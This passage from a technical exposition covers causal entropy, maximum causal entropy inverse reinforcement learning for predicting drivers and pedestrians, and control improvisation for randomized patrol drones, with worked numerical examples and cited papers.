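Each term is the information that the first sequence, up to time t, adds about the second's current value, beyond what the second's past gives. Massey showed that the largest achievable directed information per symbol is an upper limit on the rate at which a channel with feedback can carry messages. In 1998, Gerhard Kramer introduced causal conditioning and its double-bar notation, which let directed information be written as a difference of two entropies, H(Y) − H(Y ‖ X).

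Tsur and colleagues illustrate the direction of information flow with two sequences of bits. The first consists of fair coin tosses, and each day the second shows the bit that the first will show the next day. Over 11 days, the two share 10 bits of mutual information. All 10 flow from the second sequence to the first, because the second can be used to predict the first but the first's bits up to any given day don't help predict the second's bit that day.

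Massey also found a conservation law: the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed information each way, provided that one of the two directions counts only strictly earlier values. Applied to a controller, it gives the exact gap between the two entropies:

H(A ‖ S) − H(A | S) = Σ over t of I(A₁…A_{t−1} ; S_t | S₁…S_{t−1})

The right-hand side is the information that flows from the actions to later states. For the drone in the wind, it is the 0.531 bits that an observer learns about the drone's choice from its next position. Causal entropy is the sum of this information and the uncertainty about the actions that remains after the observer has seen all the positions.

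### Leaving out the world's randomness

Path entropy, which Savas and colleagues maximize, includes randomness from chance events as well as from the controller's choices. Suppose a drone can only fly forward, and at each step the wind pushes it aside with probability 0.1. Over ten steps, its path entropy is 4.69 bits, but its causal entropy is zero because it never has a choice of action.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two contributions. For a memoryless policy and a known starting state, the entropy of a whole run of states and actions is

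H(S, A) = Σ over t of H(S_t | S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}) + H(A ‖ S)

The first sum is the world's randomness and the second term is the controller's. For the drone that chooses by a fair coin and drifts one time in ten, the total is 0.469 + 1 = 1.469 bits. Savas and colleagues use a version that measures the entropy of the states alone, which is 1 bit here because the drone is equally likely to end up on either side. When the current state and action determine the next state, the first sum is zero and the entropy of the run equals the causal entropy.

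Gleave and Toyer warn that maximizing the entropy of the whole run, or path entropy, favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Suppose a drone can take a sheltered street, which always leads to the same place, or a windy one, which leads to any of four other places with equal probability. Path entropy is highest when all five places are equally likely, so the planner sends the drone down the windy street four times in five. The path entropy is then log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but the choice of street accounts for only 0.722 bits. If the planner maximizes causal entropy instead, it chooses each street half the time, and the choice has 1 bit of entropy.

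Which policy is better for patrol depends on how well the attacker can forecast the wind. An attacker who can't forecast it guesses the drone's destination correctly 20% of the time under the first policy and 50% under the second. An attacker who can forecast it perfectly is right 80% of the time under the first policy and still 50% under the second. Causal entropy is the more conservative measure because it excludes uncertainty that a better-informed attacker could remove.

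Chance can also make a randomness requirement ineffective if it caps the probability of each run, as Fremont and Seshia's did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a case in which chance puts the drone on one of 100 launch pads with equal probability. One pad has a single exit and each of the others has, say, two. The run from the single-exit pad has probability 0.01 whatever the controller does, so no policy can satisfy a cap below 0.01. Every policy satisfies a cap of 0.01, even one that always takes the same exit from each pad, because no run can be more likely than that. The causal entropy of these policies ranges from 0 to 0.99 bits, so requiring 0.9 bits would force the drone to vary its exit.

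### Working backwards from the last step

In a two-stage example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the controller first picks one of two actions with equal probability, and then a second player moves. If the second player always makes the same move, then half the time the controller makes a second choice between two equally likely actions. The first choice contributes 1 bit and the second contributes 1 bit with probability one half, so the causal entropy is 1.5 bits. The second player's moves add no entropy of their own and matter only because they affect how often the controller chooses again.

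Longer runs need a more systematic method, because 20 choices between two actions already produce over a million possible sequences. For a memoryless policy, let H_t(s) be the causal entropy still to come from state s at step t. It is zero once the run has ended, and before that

H_t(s) = H(π(· | s)) + Σ over actions a of π(a | s) · Σ over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · H_{t+1}(s′)

The first term is the entropy of the current choice and the rest is the expected entropy of later ones. The calculation starts at the last step and moves back, handling each state once per step. In the two-stage example:

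1. At the second choice, nothing remains afterwards, so the value is 1 bit.
2. Where the run ends without a second choice, the value is 0.
3. At the first choice, the value is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 bits.

As with the two junctions on the way to the target, fair coins are not the most random policy here. Taking the action that leads to the second choice two times in three raises the causal entropy to 1.58 bits. Choosing uniformly among the available actions maximizes causal entropy only if the same amount of entropy remains after every action. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the claim without this condition, but their own equations give the two-to-one split.

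### Actions with the same effect

Like weighted policy entropy, causal entropy counts differences between actions even when an observer can't see them, so a policy with more causal entropy can be easier to predict. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same place. Choosing uniformly gives the highest causal entropy, 1.58 bits, but an observer who guesses the more likely place is right two-thirds of the time. If the controller instead gives the action that leads elsewhere a probability of one half and splits the rest evenly between the other two, causal entropy falls to 1.5 bits and the observer is right only half the time.

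Baram and colleagues propose to measure the entropy of the next state instead, and split it into two parts:

H(S′ | s) = H(S′ | s, A) + I(A ; S′ | s)

The first part is the world's randomness. The second is the information the action carries about the next state, which is zero if all the actions have the same effect. Baram and colleagues call the second part action redundancy, although more redundant actions make it smaller. They concentrate on this part and leave out the world's randomness, which they consider undesirable in a controller. For the drone in the wind, action redundancy is 0.531 bits, the same as the directed information from the drone's choice to its next position.

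A program can estimate this part without a full model of the world. It learns to estimate the probability of each action given the states before and after, then compares that probability with the policy's. When the drone's position matches its choice, the probability of that choice rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which counts as log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. When it doesn't match, the probability falls to 0.1, which counts as −2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits.

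Baram and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent starts at the bottom right and has to reach the top left. They gave it several copies of the action "right". With seven copies and one action for each other direction, an agent choosing uniformly would move right 70% of the time, away from its goal. They report that correcting for redundancy helped there and on standard benchmarks of video games and simulated robots.

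If the outcome of each action is deterministic, the repair amounts to merging the actions that lead to the same state, which a designer can often do by hand. The designer must still decide which differences between states matter. For example, the drone's height matters to someone trying to shoot it down but may not matter to a thief.

### A predictable moment in a random run

Causal entropy is a total over the run, so it doesn't show which choices are random. Suppose a drone makes ten choices between two actions on each flight. It decides the first nine by a fair coin, but the tenth is always to fly home by the same lane. Its causal entropy is 9 bits out of a possible 10, yet a thief who waits in that lane meets it on every flight. Another drone could reach the same 9 bits by favouring one action with probability 0.684 at every choice, and a thief waiting in its more likely lane would miss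 it on nearly a third of flights.

Methods that trade randomness against performance can make this worse. They add randomness where it reduces performance least, so the controller may stay most predictable at the steps that matter most to its task. If only one lane leads home quickly, the planner will randomize its other choices first. An attacker who wants to stop the delivery is likely to be interested in those predictable steps.

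Discounting makes late steps even harder to see in the total. Gleave and Toyer multiply the entropy of each later choice by another factor of γ, to match the discounting of rewards and to keep the total finite in endless tasks. With γ = 0.9, the tenth choice counts only 39% as much as the first. For endless processes, Tsur and colleagues define a causal entropy rate, which, like the ordinary entropy rate, doesn't show what happens over short periods.

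A designer can repair this by setting a minimum entropy for each step that an attacker could exploit. That may still be too weak, because the entropy of a step is an average over the situations in which the drone might reach it. Suppose the drone tosses a coin to choose its lane home on dry days but always takes the same lane when it rains. If it rains one day in ten, the step still has 0.9 bits of entropy, but the thief can predict the lane by waiting for rain. The minimum therefore has to apply in every situation an attacker could recognise, just as BRLP sets minimum action probabilities for each state.

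### The best guess at a whole run

Causal entropy is also an average over outcomes, so it can be high even when one run is very likely. For example, the drone with a favourite route has 11 bits of causal entropy if it chooses its route at take-off. Min-entropy reveals the favourite in a single choice like this one, but a run that involves chance requires a version of min-entropy that excludes the world's randomness.

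One way to get it is to calculate the best chance of naming every action correctly, for an observer who knows the policy and sees each state before guessing. This chance, G, also follows from working backwards. It is 1 at the end of the run, and before that

G_t(s) = max over actions a of π(a | s) · Σ over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · G_{t+1}(s′)

In the two-stage example, G is 1/2 with fair coins and 1/3 with the two-to-one split. In the example with 100 launch pads, a drone that always takes the same exit has G = 1, and one that tosses a coin wherever it can has G = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. A limit on G would therefore distinguish these two controllers, which the cap on the probability of each run does not.

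The calculation still uses actions, so equivalent actions must be merged first. Otherwise, a guard whose software chooses at random between two commands for standing still would have G = 1/2 after one step and less than 1/1000 after ten, even though it never leaves the gate.

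## Behaviour prediction: how a single-plan model goes wrong

Ziebart and colleagues needed causal entropy to predict what other agents will do. In that use, the controller is a model of another agent, such as a driver, a pedestrian or the operator of a rival drone. The simplest such model works out the best plan for reaching the agent's goal and assumes the agent will follow it, so every other action has probability zero. A single driver who turns the other way refutes the model, and a planner that relied on it will not have prepared for that turn.

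### Two routes to work

Suppose two routes lead to the same place, one taking 10 minutes and the other 11, and 70% of drivers take the faster one. Log loss measures how well a model's probabilities fit these choices. It is the average surprise of what drivers do, calculated with the model's probabilities:

loss = −Σ over routes of (share of drivers) · log₂(model's probability)

| Model | Probability of the faster route | Log loss (bits) |
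|---|---|---|
| Single best plan | 1 | Infinite |
| Single best plan with a 1% allowance for error | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights of e to the power of minus the time | 0.73 | 0.885 |
| Observed shares | 0.70 | 0.881 |

The single-plan model has an infinite loss because 30% of drivers take a route it rules out. A small allowance for error makes the loss finite, but still twice that of a coin toss. The fourth model gives each route a weight of e^(−time in minutes), so the faster route has probability e⁻¹⁰/(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹), or 0.73. Its loss is very close to 0.881 bits, the entropy of the drivers' choice, which is the lowest loss any model can have.

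For someone who needs only a best guess, the single-plan model works as well as the exponential model, because both predict the faster route and are right 70% of the time. The probabilities matter when one mistake is much worse than another. For example, a self-driving car may be waiting to pull out in front of a driver who will turn off before reaching it if heading for the faster route. Pulling out gains 1 if the driver turns off and loses 100 if not, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a turn exceeds 100/101, about 99%. A car using the single-plan model pulls out and loses 29.3 on average. A car using the exponential model waits, as does one that assumes a 50% chance of a turn. A rough estimate is enough for this decision, provided that it isn't zero or one.

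### Inferring what an agent wants

The exponential model assumes that drivers care only about time. A predictor usually has to learn what an agent cares about by watching it. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do this by looking for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, called demonstrations. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward and works out the behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that the regulator could use inverse reinforcement learning to turn flight records into a model of the new drone.

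Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every action has a reward of zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching averages instead. The modeller chooses features of the behaviour, such as miles driven on motorways, and looks for a policy whose average total of each feature equals the agent's. If the agent's true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy earns the same average reward as the agent, whatever the weights.

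Many different models can still match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of motorway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids motorways and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that trip until the totals are right. To exclude such solutions, they choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the totals, because it adds no preferences beyond what the totals require.

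The 2010 model of Ziebart and colleagues also matches the observed averages, but otherwise maximizes causal entropy. For the two routes, the observed average travel time is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 11 = 10.3 minutes. Only a 70/30 split has that average, so the model recovers the shares exactly.

A reward also lets the model predict choices that nobody has made yet. If roadworks add two minutes to the faster road, it becomes a minute slower than the other road, and the fitted model predicts that 70% of drivers will take the other road. A table of past frequencies would still predict 70% on the road with the roadworks, and the single-plan model would predict that every driver takes the other road.

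### The soft Bellman equations

The fitted model has the same form as the behaviour of an agent that gains from both reward and randomness. It maximizes

λ · (expected total reward) + causal entropy

where λ, the rationality coefficient, sets how much reward counts relative to entropy. The solution comes from working backwards, as in ordinary planning. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, including the entropy still to come. The best action probabilities π in that state maximize

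Σ over actions a of π(a) · [Q(s, a) − log π(a)]

subject to adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a common constant gives Q(s, a) − log π(a) − 1 = constant, so each probability is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Substituting these probabilities back into the sum gives the value of the state, and the result is a set of three equations:

- Q(s, a) = λ r(s, a) + Σ over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)
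- V(s) = log Σ over actions a of exp Q(s, a)
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations, written here without a discount factor and with V equal to zero at the end of the run. They differ from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the second line, where the logarithm of a sum of exponentials (log-sum-exp) replaces the maximum. With λ = 1 and values of −10 and −11, the maximum is −10 and the log-sum-exp is −9.69, which equals the average reward of −10.27 plus 0.58 nats of entropy.

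At λ = 0 the reward has no effect on the model, and its causal entropy is the highest possible. As λ grows, the model approaches the single best plan. At λ = 5 it gives the faster route a probability of 0.993. Designers use the same equations to build controllers with a chosen amount of randomness.

To fit the model, a program guesses weights for the features, solves the equations backwards for the policy, and then runs the policy forwards to find its average features. It raises the weight of any feature whose average is higher for the agent than for the model, lowers the others, and repeats. With λ = 1, the two-route model has an average journey of 10.27 minutes. The drivers' average is 10.3, so the program reduces λ to 0.847, where the two averages agree. Gleave and Toyer show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, matching the averages is equivalent to choosing the weights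 that make the recorded behaviour most probable. They add that this second method, maximum likelihood, also works with other rewards, such as neural networks. The justification from matching averages doesn't apply to those rewards, but the method still seems to work well in practice.

The log-sum-exp affects predictions when one road divides further on. As at the drone's two junctions, that road is worth more because it leaves a choice open, so three equally good routes each have a probability of one third. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with a model that compares only the best outcome of each turn and so gives the route that branches off alone a higher probability than either of the others.

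Causal entropy counts actions separately even when they have the same effect, so predictions also depend on how the modeller draws the map. If the map shows the 10-minute road as two parallel lanes that count as separate routes, the exponential model's probability for that road rises from 0.73 to 0.84. In *LESS is More* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction that makes similar paths share probability instead of each receiving a full portion.

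### A guarantee for the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy model minimizes the worst-case log loss. Imagine a game in which the predictor chooses a model P, and an opponent then picks the agent's true behaviour P̃ from everything consistent with the observed averages. The model solves

min over P, max over P̃, of −E[log P(A ‖ S)]

where the expectation is over runs produced by P̃. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

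- The agent's true behaviour has exactly the feature averages used to fit the model.
- The predictor knows the probabilities with which the world responds to each action.
- The predictor forecasts each action using only what has been revealed by then.
- Some policy that gives every available action a positive probability can produce the averages.

This follows from the soft Bellman equations. The surprise of each action is V(s) − Q(s, a). When we add up the surprises along a run, each V after the first cancels on average with the V inside the previous Q, because the model uses the world's actual transition probabilities. This leaves the value of the starting state minus the weighted feature averages. Every permitted behaviour has the same averages, so the model has the same loss against all of them. Any other model has a higher loss against at least one, the maximum causal entropy behaviour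 itself.

For example, suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and the predictor knows only that the average journey takes 11. The model gives each route a probability of one third, so its loss is 1.58 bits whichever routes the drivers take. A predictor who puts 80% on the middle route and 10% on each of the others has a lower loss if everyone takes the middle route. But if half the drivers take the fastest route and half the slowest, the average is still 11 minutes and that predictor's loss is 3.32 bits.

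The guarantee sets an upper bound on the loss, which is low only if the features carry a good deal of information about the behaviour. If everyone takes the middle route, a predictor that just counted cars would have a loss close to zero.

The first assumption may not hold when the sample is small. If the data cover only ten drivers, and all ten took the faster of the two roads, the observed average is 10 minutes. Only the single-plan model matches that, so an exact fit would bring back the original problem. Ziebart and colleagues note that the modeller can allow for uncertainty by letting the averages differ slightly, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. The second assumption can also fail, for example if the demonstrations come from dry roads and the predictions are for icy ones. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) extends the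 worst-case argument to problems where the demonstrator and the learner face different transition probabilities.

### Predicting a gamble

The two 2008 papers use an earlier model that assigns probabilities to whole paths. It agrees with the causal model when each action has only one possible outcome. When chance affects the outcomes, it weights each path by the exponential of its reward times the probability of the chance events along it, and its predictions can be badly wrong.

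Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that gains or loses 2 with equal probability. With λ = 1, the safe path has a weight of e⁰ = 1, and the two gamble paths have a combined weight of 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻² ≈ 3.76. The path-based model therefore gives the gamble a probability of 3.76/4.76, or about 79%. The causal model averages over the outcomes before taking the exponential. Both actions are worth 0 on average, so it gives each a probability of 50%.

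The path-based model counts the good outcome as though the agent could choose it. Taken literally, its path probabilities imply that the agent wins 98% of its gambles. The model also predicts that the agent will usually take a bad gamble. If the possible loss is 4 instead of 2, the gamble loses 1 on average. The causal model's predicted probability of gambling then falls to 27%, while the path-based model's stays at 79%.

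Ziebart and colleagues describe the agent in such a model as able to ignore chance in exchange for a penalty, the logarithm of the outcome's probability. A large enough reward always outweighs this penalty. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 or a loss of 100. If the discount factor is small enough, the path-based model predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut to a slower route that always reaches the reward.

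Ziebart and colleagues (2010) compared the two kinds of model on simulated chases. Three agents moved on a four-by-four grid, each with the goal of being near the others or far from them, and each move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The models learned from five runs of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. The simulated agents followed optimal policies for various planning horizons, so the comparison shows that causality matters for predicting planners who face chance, but not that people plan this way.

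### Taxi drivers and pedestrians

The main early test of these methods on people used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded the shortest and noisiest, and trained their model on 20% of the rest. The model learned a penalty for each kind of road and turn, then predicted the most likely route for each of the 7,403 remaining trips.

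The maximum entropy model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance actually driven on 53.0% of trips. The figure was 43.1% for a model that predicted the fastest route and 50.4% for one that compared only the best outcome of each turn. These scores depend only on the single most likely route, so the improvement over the fastest-route model comes from a better estimate of what drivers want and doesn't test the maximum entropy model's probabilities. The average log probability of the routes, which does test them, was −6.85 for the maximum entropy model and −7.91 for the model that compared best outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues give no figure for the fastest-route model, which predicts a single route and has no probabilities for the others.

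*Navigate Like a Cabbie* trained on 80% of the trips and added conditions such as traffic and the time of day. When the destination was known, Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted 93.2% of 55,725 turns, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on past frequencies at each junction. Giving the frequency model a more exact destination made its predictions less accurate, because few earlier trips had ended in the same place. A model with a reward can combine evidence from trips to different places, an advantage separate from randomness.

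Both papers treat the road network as deterministic, since a driver who turns left does go left. The path-based and causal models agree in that case, so the taxi results support probabilistic planning models in general but can't show whether causality matters for real drivers.

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) trained a model to predict how people move through a building, so that a robot could reach its goal without getting in their way. The model learns how strongly people favour or avoid features of their surroundings, so it can still make predictions after someone moves the furniture. In *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012) used a maximum entropy method to predict how people walk around one another. They report that it outperformed the popular social forces method, which treats pedestrians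 as particles that attract and repel each other, and they used it to steer a real robot.

### Inferring a task instead of a reward

Some goals are hard to express as a reward for each step. Whether a drone has visited four houses in any order depends on its whole flight. A planner who adds a reward for visiting houses to a penalty for collisions also has to decide how many visits outweigh one collision. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2020), Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and Sanjit Seshia infer a task that each run either completes or fails. Such tasks are easy to combine, because a planner can require the drone both to visit all four houses and to avoid every collision.

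The method uses the maximum causal entropy model to estimate how probable each candidate task is, given the demonstrations. Visiting all four houses explains much about the flights because a drone flying at random would rarely do it, whereas a task that random flight would always complete, such as staying on the map, explains nothing about them.

The model has to track the run so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the run's length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use binary decision diagrams, which store a tree of decisions compactly by merging identical branches. This reduces the calculation from exponential to polynomial time.

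### Models that collapse onto one future

Developers of self-driving cars now mostly predict other road users with neural networks trained on recorded traffic. These models can predict a single future even when nobody has assumed a single best plan. If half the cars at a fork go left and half go right, the single path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two roads, where no car goes. Most recent models therefore output several possible paths with a probability for each.

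A common benchmark score counts only the predicted path closest to what happened. A model that predicts both routes to work therefore gets the same score whether it gives the faster one a probability of 70% or 1%. The score rewards variety, which is useful for testing, but planning also requires the probability of each path. Some benchmarks add a penalty for poor probabilities.

Models designed to predict several possible futures can still miss the one that happens. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Maarten Hugenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested four models that jointly predict the movements of several road users. They focused on safety-critical encounters where the main uncertainty is who will go first. The models sometimes left out the correct order, in some cases until just before it became inevitable. Predictions generally improved as the encounter drew closer, but by then the vehicle has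 less time to brake.

It is harder to tell how much a better prediction improves the driving. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Phong Tran and colleagues found that accuracy on recorded traffic was a poor guide to how well a simulated car drove. Recorded vehicles do the same thing whatever the car does, while vehicles on the road react to it. Slow predictors also leave the planner less time to plan. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo got a more favourable result with one family of models trained on 500,000 hours of driving. As the models grew and their training loss fell, their driving in interactive simulation improved.

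The two results are compatible, because Tran and colleagues compared very different kinds of predictor, while the Waymo study varied the size of one kind. Neither study isolates the harm done when a predictor leaves out a second likely future. The pulling-out example shows how large that harm could be, but the costs in it are invented.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring the loss in performance for robots and software that work with people. The experiment used a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves came to rely on a partner who played as they did, and they scored much worse with people than with their copies. Agents trained with a model learned from recorded human play did better with people, although that model was far from perfect.

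### People who err in the same way every time

Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the model treat an agent's poor choices as random mistakes. Critics object that when people depart from the best plan, they often follow a pattern. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 students to choose routes for familiar trips under six conditions, such as rush hour or after snow. On the trip where the students disagreed most, 15 of the 21 changed their route with the conditions.

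Drivers may have good reasons for such choices that the model leaves out. A model based on travel time, for example, doesn't account for a driver avoiding a steep road after snow. One remedy is to add the missing features. For the taxi drivers, adding the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports raised the accuracy of turn predictions from 91.0% to 93.2%.

Habits need a different remedy. The 70/30 split between the two routes could mean that every driver chooses at random each morning, or that 70% always take one road and 30% always take the other. Both possibilities look the same on the first day. On the second day, a predictor that remembers each driver's choice and allows for habit has no further loss if the habits are fixed, while a model with fresh noise each day loses another 0.881 bits. Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses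 this by putting probabilities on whole policies instead of separate actions and updating them while observing a person. In the soup game, this method predicted people about as well as models trained on recorded human play, with far less data.

A mistaken belief is harder to model. Suppose 80% of drivers take the slower, 11-minute road because they wrongly think it is faster. No positive λ gives that road a probability above one half. A negative λ fits the data, but it implies that drivers prefer longer trips. If roadworks then added five minutes to the slower road, the model would predict that nearly everyone takes that road.

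More data of the same kind may not reveal the error. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even with a preference for simple explanations. Either explanation gives the same forecast while conditions stay the same, but once they change, the predictor needs further evidence about what the drivers believe.

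The log-loss theorem is a partial defence because it doesn't assume that people choose at random. The model's randomness can represent the predictor's ignorance, and the guarantee covers even an agent that makes the same error every time, as long as its feature averages match. The guarantee fails if the error changes those averages in a new situation.

A robot can also watch for signs that its model is wrong. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, by Jaime Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), the robot keeps re-estimating λ as a person moves. If the person does something that was unlikely under the model, λ falls, the predictions spread out and the robot keeps a greater distance. With λ = 0.2, for instance, the predicted probability of the faster of the two routes drops to 55%.

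A robot can also be too cautious. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, 2010) showed that a robot in a dense crowd can judge every path unsafe and stop moving. Predicting each person separately, even more accurately, doesn't solve the problem, because a packed crowd may have no free path until people make room. The robot's model has to include how people respond to the robot, and they can make room more easily if they can tell where it is going.

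## Building a controller with a required amount of randomness

A random controller must still do its job, and Fremont and Seshia warn that adding randomness ad hoc can easily break a controller that worked without it. A small game from their paper shows how. A counter starts at 0, and a controller and an opponent take turns, with the controller going first, until each has moved twice. Each move raises the counter by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and the counter must never go above 2 or below −2.

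A controller that always returns the counter to 0 wins easily. To make it less predictable, the designer could replace its second move with a random choice among the three moves one time in ten. An opponent who always moves up would then break the limit one time in thirty, because the random choice sometimes raises the counter to 2 just before the opponent's last move.

One remedy is to randomize only among safe moves. Katis and colleagues consider a robot on a line that must stay at position 0 or above. At each turn, the environment pushes the robot by at most one place, and the controller responds with a move of at most one place. A standard synthesis tool, which generates controllers automatically from a specification, produced one that moves left whenever a push would leave the robot at 1, so the robot keeps returning to 0, the last safe position. The random version can move left, stay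 put or move right whenever the push would leave the robot at 1 or higher. It is always safe, but its specification doesn't set how random it has to be.

### Control improvisation

Control improvisation makes the amount of randomness part of the specification. It began in 2013 as a way for computers to improvise music, and *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) developed it into a general theory. The designer sets a hard constraint, a soft constraint and a randomness constraint, as the regulator does for its test drone. The simplest randomness constraint caps the probability of each behaviour at ρ. A controller that satisfies all three constraints is called an improviser.

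When there is no opponent, a designer can check whether an improviser exists by counting behaviours. At least 1/ρ behaviours must satisfy the hard constraint, because with fewer, their probabilities could not sum to 1 without one exceeding the cap ρ. If the soft constraint must hold with probability p, at least p/ρ of those behaviours must also satisfy it.

In a demonstration on a web page by Fremont, a drone must survey five places, never the same one twice in a row, and recharge after at most three visits. On 80% of flights it should visit each place exactly once. The most random improviser assigns no route a probability above about 1/2000. A rough count gives a similar figure. The five places can be visited in 120 orders, with 13 ways to fit charging stops between the visits, so there are 1,560 routes without a repeat. If these share 80% of the probability equally, each has a probability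 of about 1/1950.

### Width: the behaviours an opponent can't prevent

An opponent makes it harder to count the behaviours available to the controller, because the opponent's moves can rule some of them out. Fremont and Seshia therefore define the width of a set of behaviours as the number of them that the controller can keep possible whatever the opponent does. The opponent may affect which behaviours remain, but it cannot reduce their number below the width.

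Width follows from working backwards. On the controller's turn, the program adds up the widths after each of its moves. On the opponent's turn, it takes the smallest. For the counter game's hard constraint, the steps are:

1. Before the opponent's last move, the counter has to be at −1, 0 or 1, or the opponent could push it past the limit.
2. The controller's second move therefore has three safe options if the counter is at 0, two if it is at 1 or −1, and one if it is at 2 or −2.
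3. If the controller began by staying at 0, the opponent can reduce its safe options to two. If it began by moving up or down, the opponent can push the counter further out and leave it only one.
4. The width is the sum over the three first moves, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

The soft constraint is that the counter ends at 0 or above. The controller can guarantee this only if its second move leaves the counter at 1, since from 0 the opponent could still move down. The opponent can prevent that unless the controller's first move was up, and even then the opponent can leave the controller only one second move that works. The width for both constraints together is 1.

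Fremont and Seshia prove that an improviser exists exactly when the first width is at least 1/ρ and the second is at least p/ρ, where ρ is the cap and p is the required success probability. If both are 1/2, the widths must be at least 2 and 1. The game's widths are 4 and 1, so an improviser exists. With a cap of 1/3, the second width would have to be at least 1.5, so no improviser exists. The highest success probability the controller can guarantee is the cap times the second width. Lowering the cap from 1/2 to 1/4 therefore makes the controller more random but reduces the success probability it can guarantee from 1/2 to 1/4.

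The construction chooses each move with probability proportional to the total probability of the behaviours it keeps open. The one behaviour that ensures success has probability 1/2, and the other three have probability 1/6 each. The controller therefore starts by moving up with probability 1/2, staying with probability 1/3 and moving down with probability 1/6.

A simpler controller also satisfies the constraints. It flips a fair coin to decide whether to move up or down, then keeps the counter as close as it can to 1 or −1. The cap of 1/2 limits only the probability of the most likely behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish this controller, which makes only one random choice, from the more varied one.

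No single controller does as well as possible against every opponent. Fremont and Seshia give a game in which one first move ensures success against an opponent who always goes up, and a different first move ensures it against an opponent who always goes down. Their construction guarantees the best possible result against the worst-case opponent, but it does not use the extra behaviours that become available when an opponent plays less well.

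### The drone on a seven-by-seven grid

Fremont and Seshia used this method to build the controller for their patrol drone, which has 30 moves to visit four sites. The other drone may be hostile, but it cannot enter the four sites or one other cell near the centre. The soft constraint requires that, with probability at least 3/4, the patrol drone does not visit any site twice. The controller's cap of 2.2 × 10⁻¹², the smallest for which an improviser exists, corresponds to a min-entropy of about 38.7 bits.

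That figure describes whole flights. An observer who only wants to predict the next move has at most four directions to choose from, so the best guess is right at least a quarter of the time. Many of the flights may also differ only in details that don't matter to an attacker.

The researchers ran the controller in a flight simulator, four times against a drone that chased it and four times against one that flew in a loop. The routes varied and there were no collisions, but the runs included no observer trying to predict the routes.

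The method takes polynomial time for finite automata and for simple games of reaching or avoiding places, and polynomial space for temporal logic. Finding any winning controller over a limited number of steps has the same complexity, so adding the randomness requirement does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

### How chance can satisfy the cap

Fremont and Seshia's games contain no chance events. If chance also affects the run, it can satisfy the cap even when the controller adds no randomness. In the example with 100 launch pads, a drone that always took the same exit stayed within the cap. Chance can also build up over a long run. The drone that can only fly forward is pushed aside by wind one step in ten, so its most likely path over 44 steps is the one with no gusts, which has probability 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.0097. This drone therefore meets a cap of 1%, although it never makes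 a choice.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues find this flaw in two earlier uses of control improvisation, one for changing lanes and one for imitating a household's electricity use. Both capped the probability of paths that could be indefinitely long, so the constraint did not restrict the controller.

They also object that a cap on paths, like the path-based model of behaviour, is too optimistic about chance. A controller built with such a cap will perform worse than it could with the same amount of randomness.

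### Requiring causal entropy instead

The 2021 version of control improvisation by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaces the cap with a minimum, h, on the causal entropy of the controller's actions, so randomness from the wind no longer counts. All three constraints must hold against every possible opponent.

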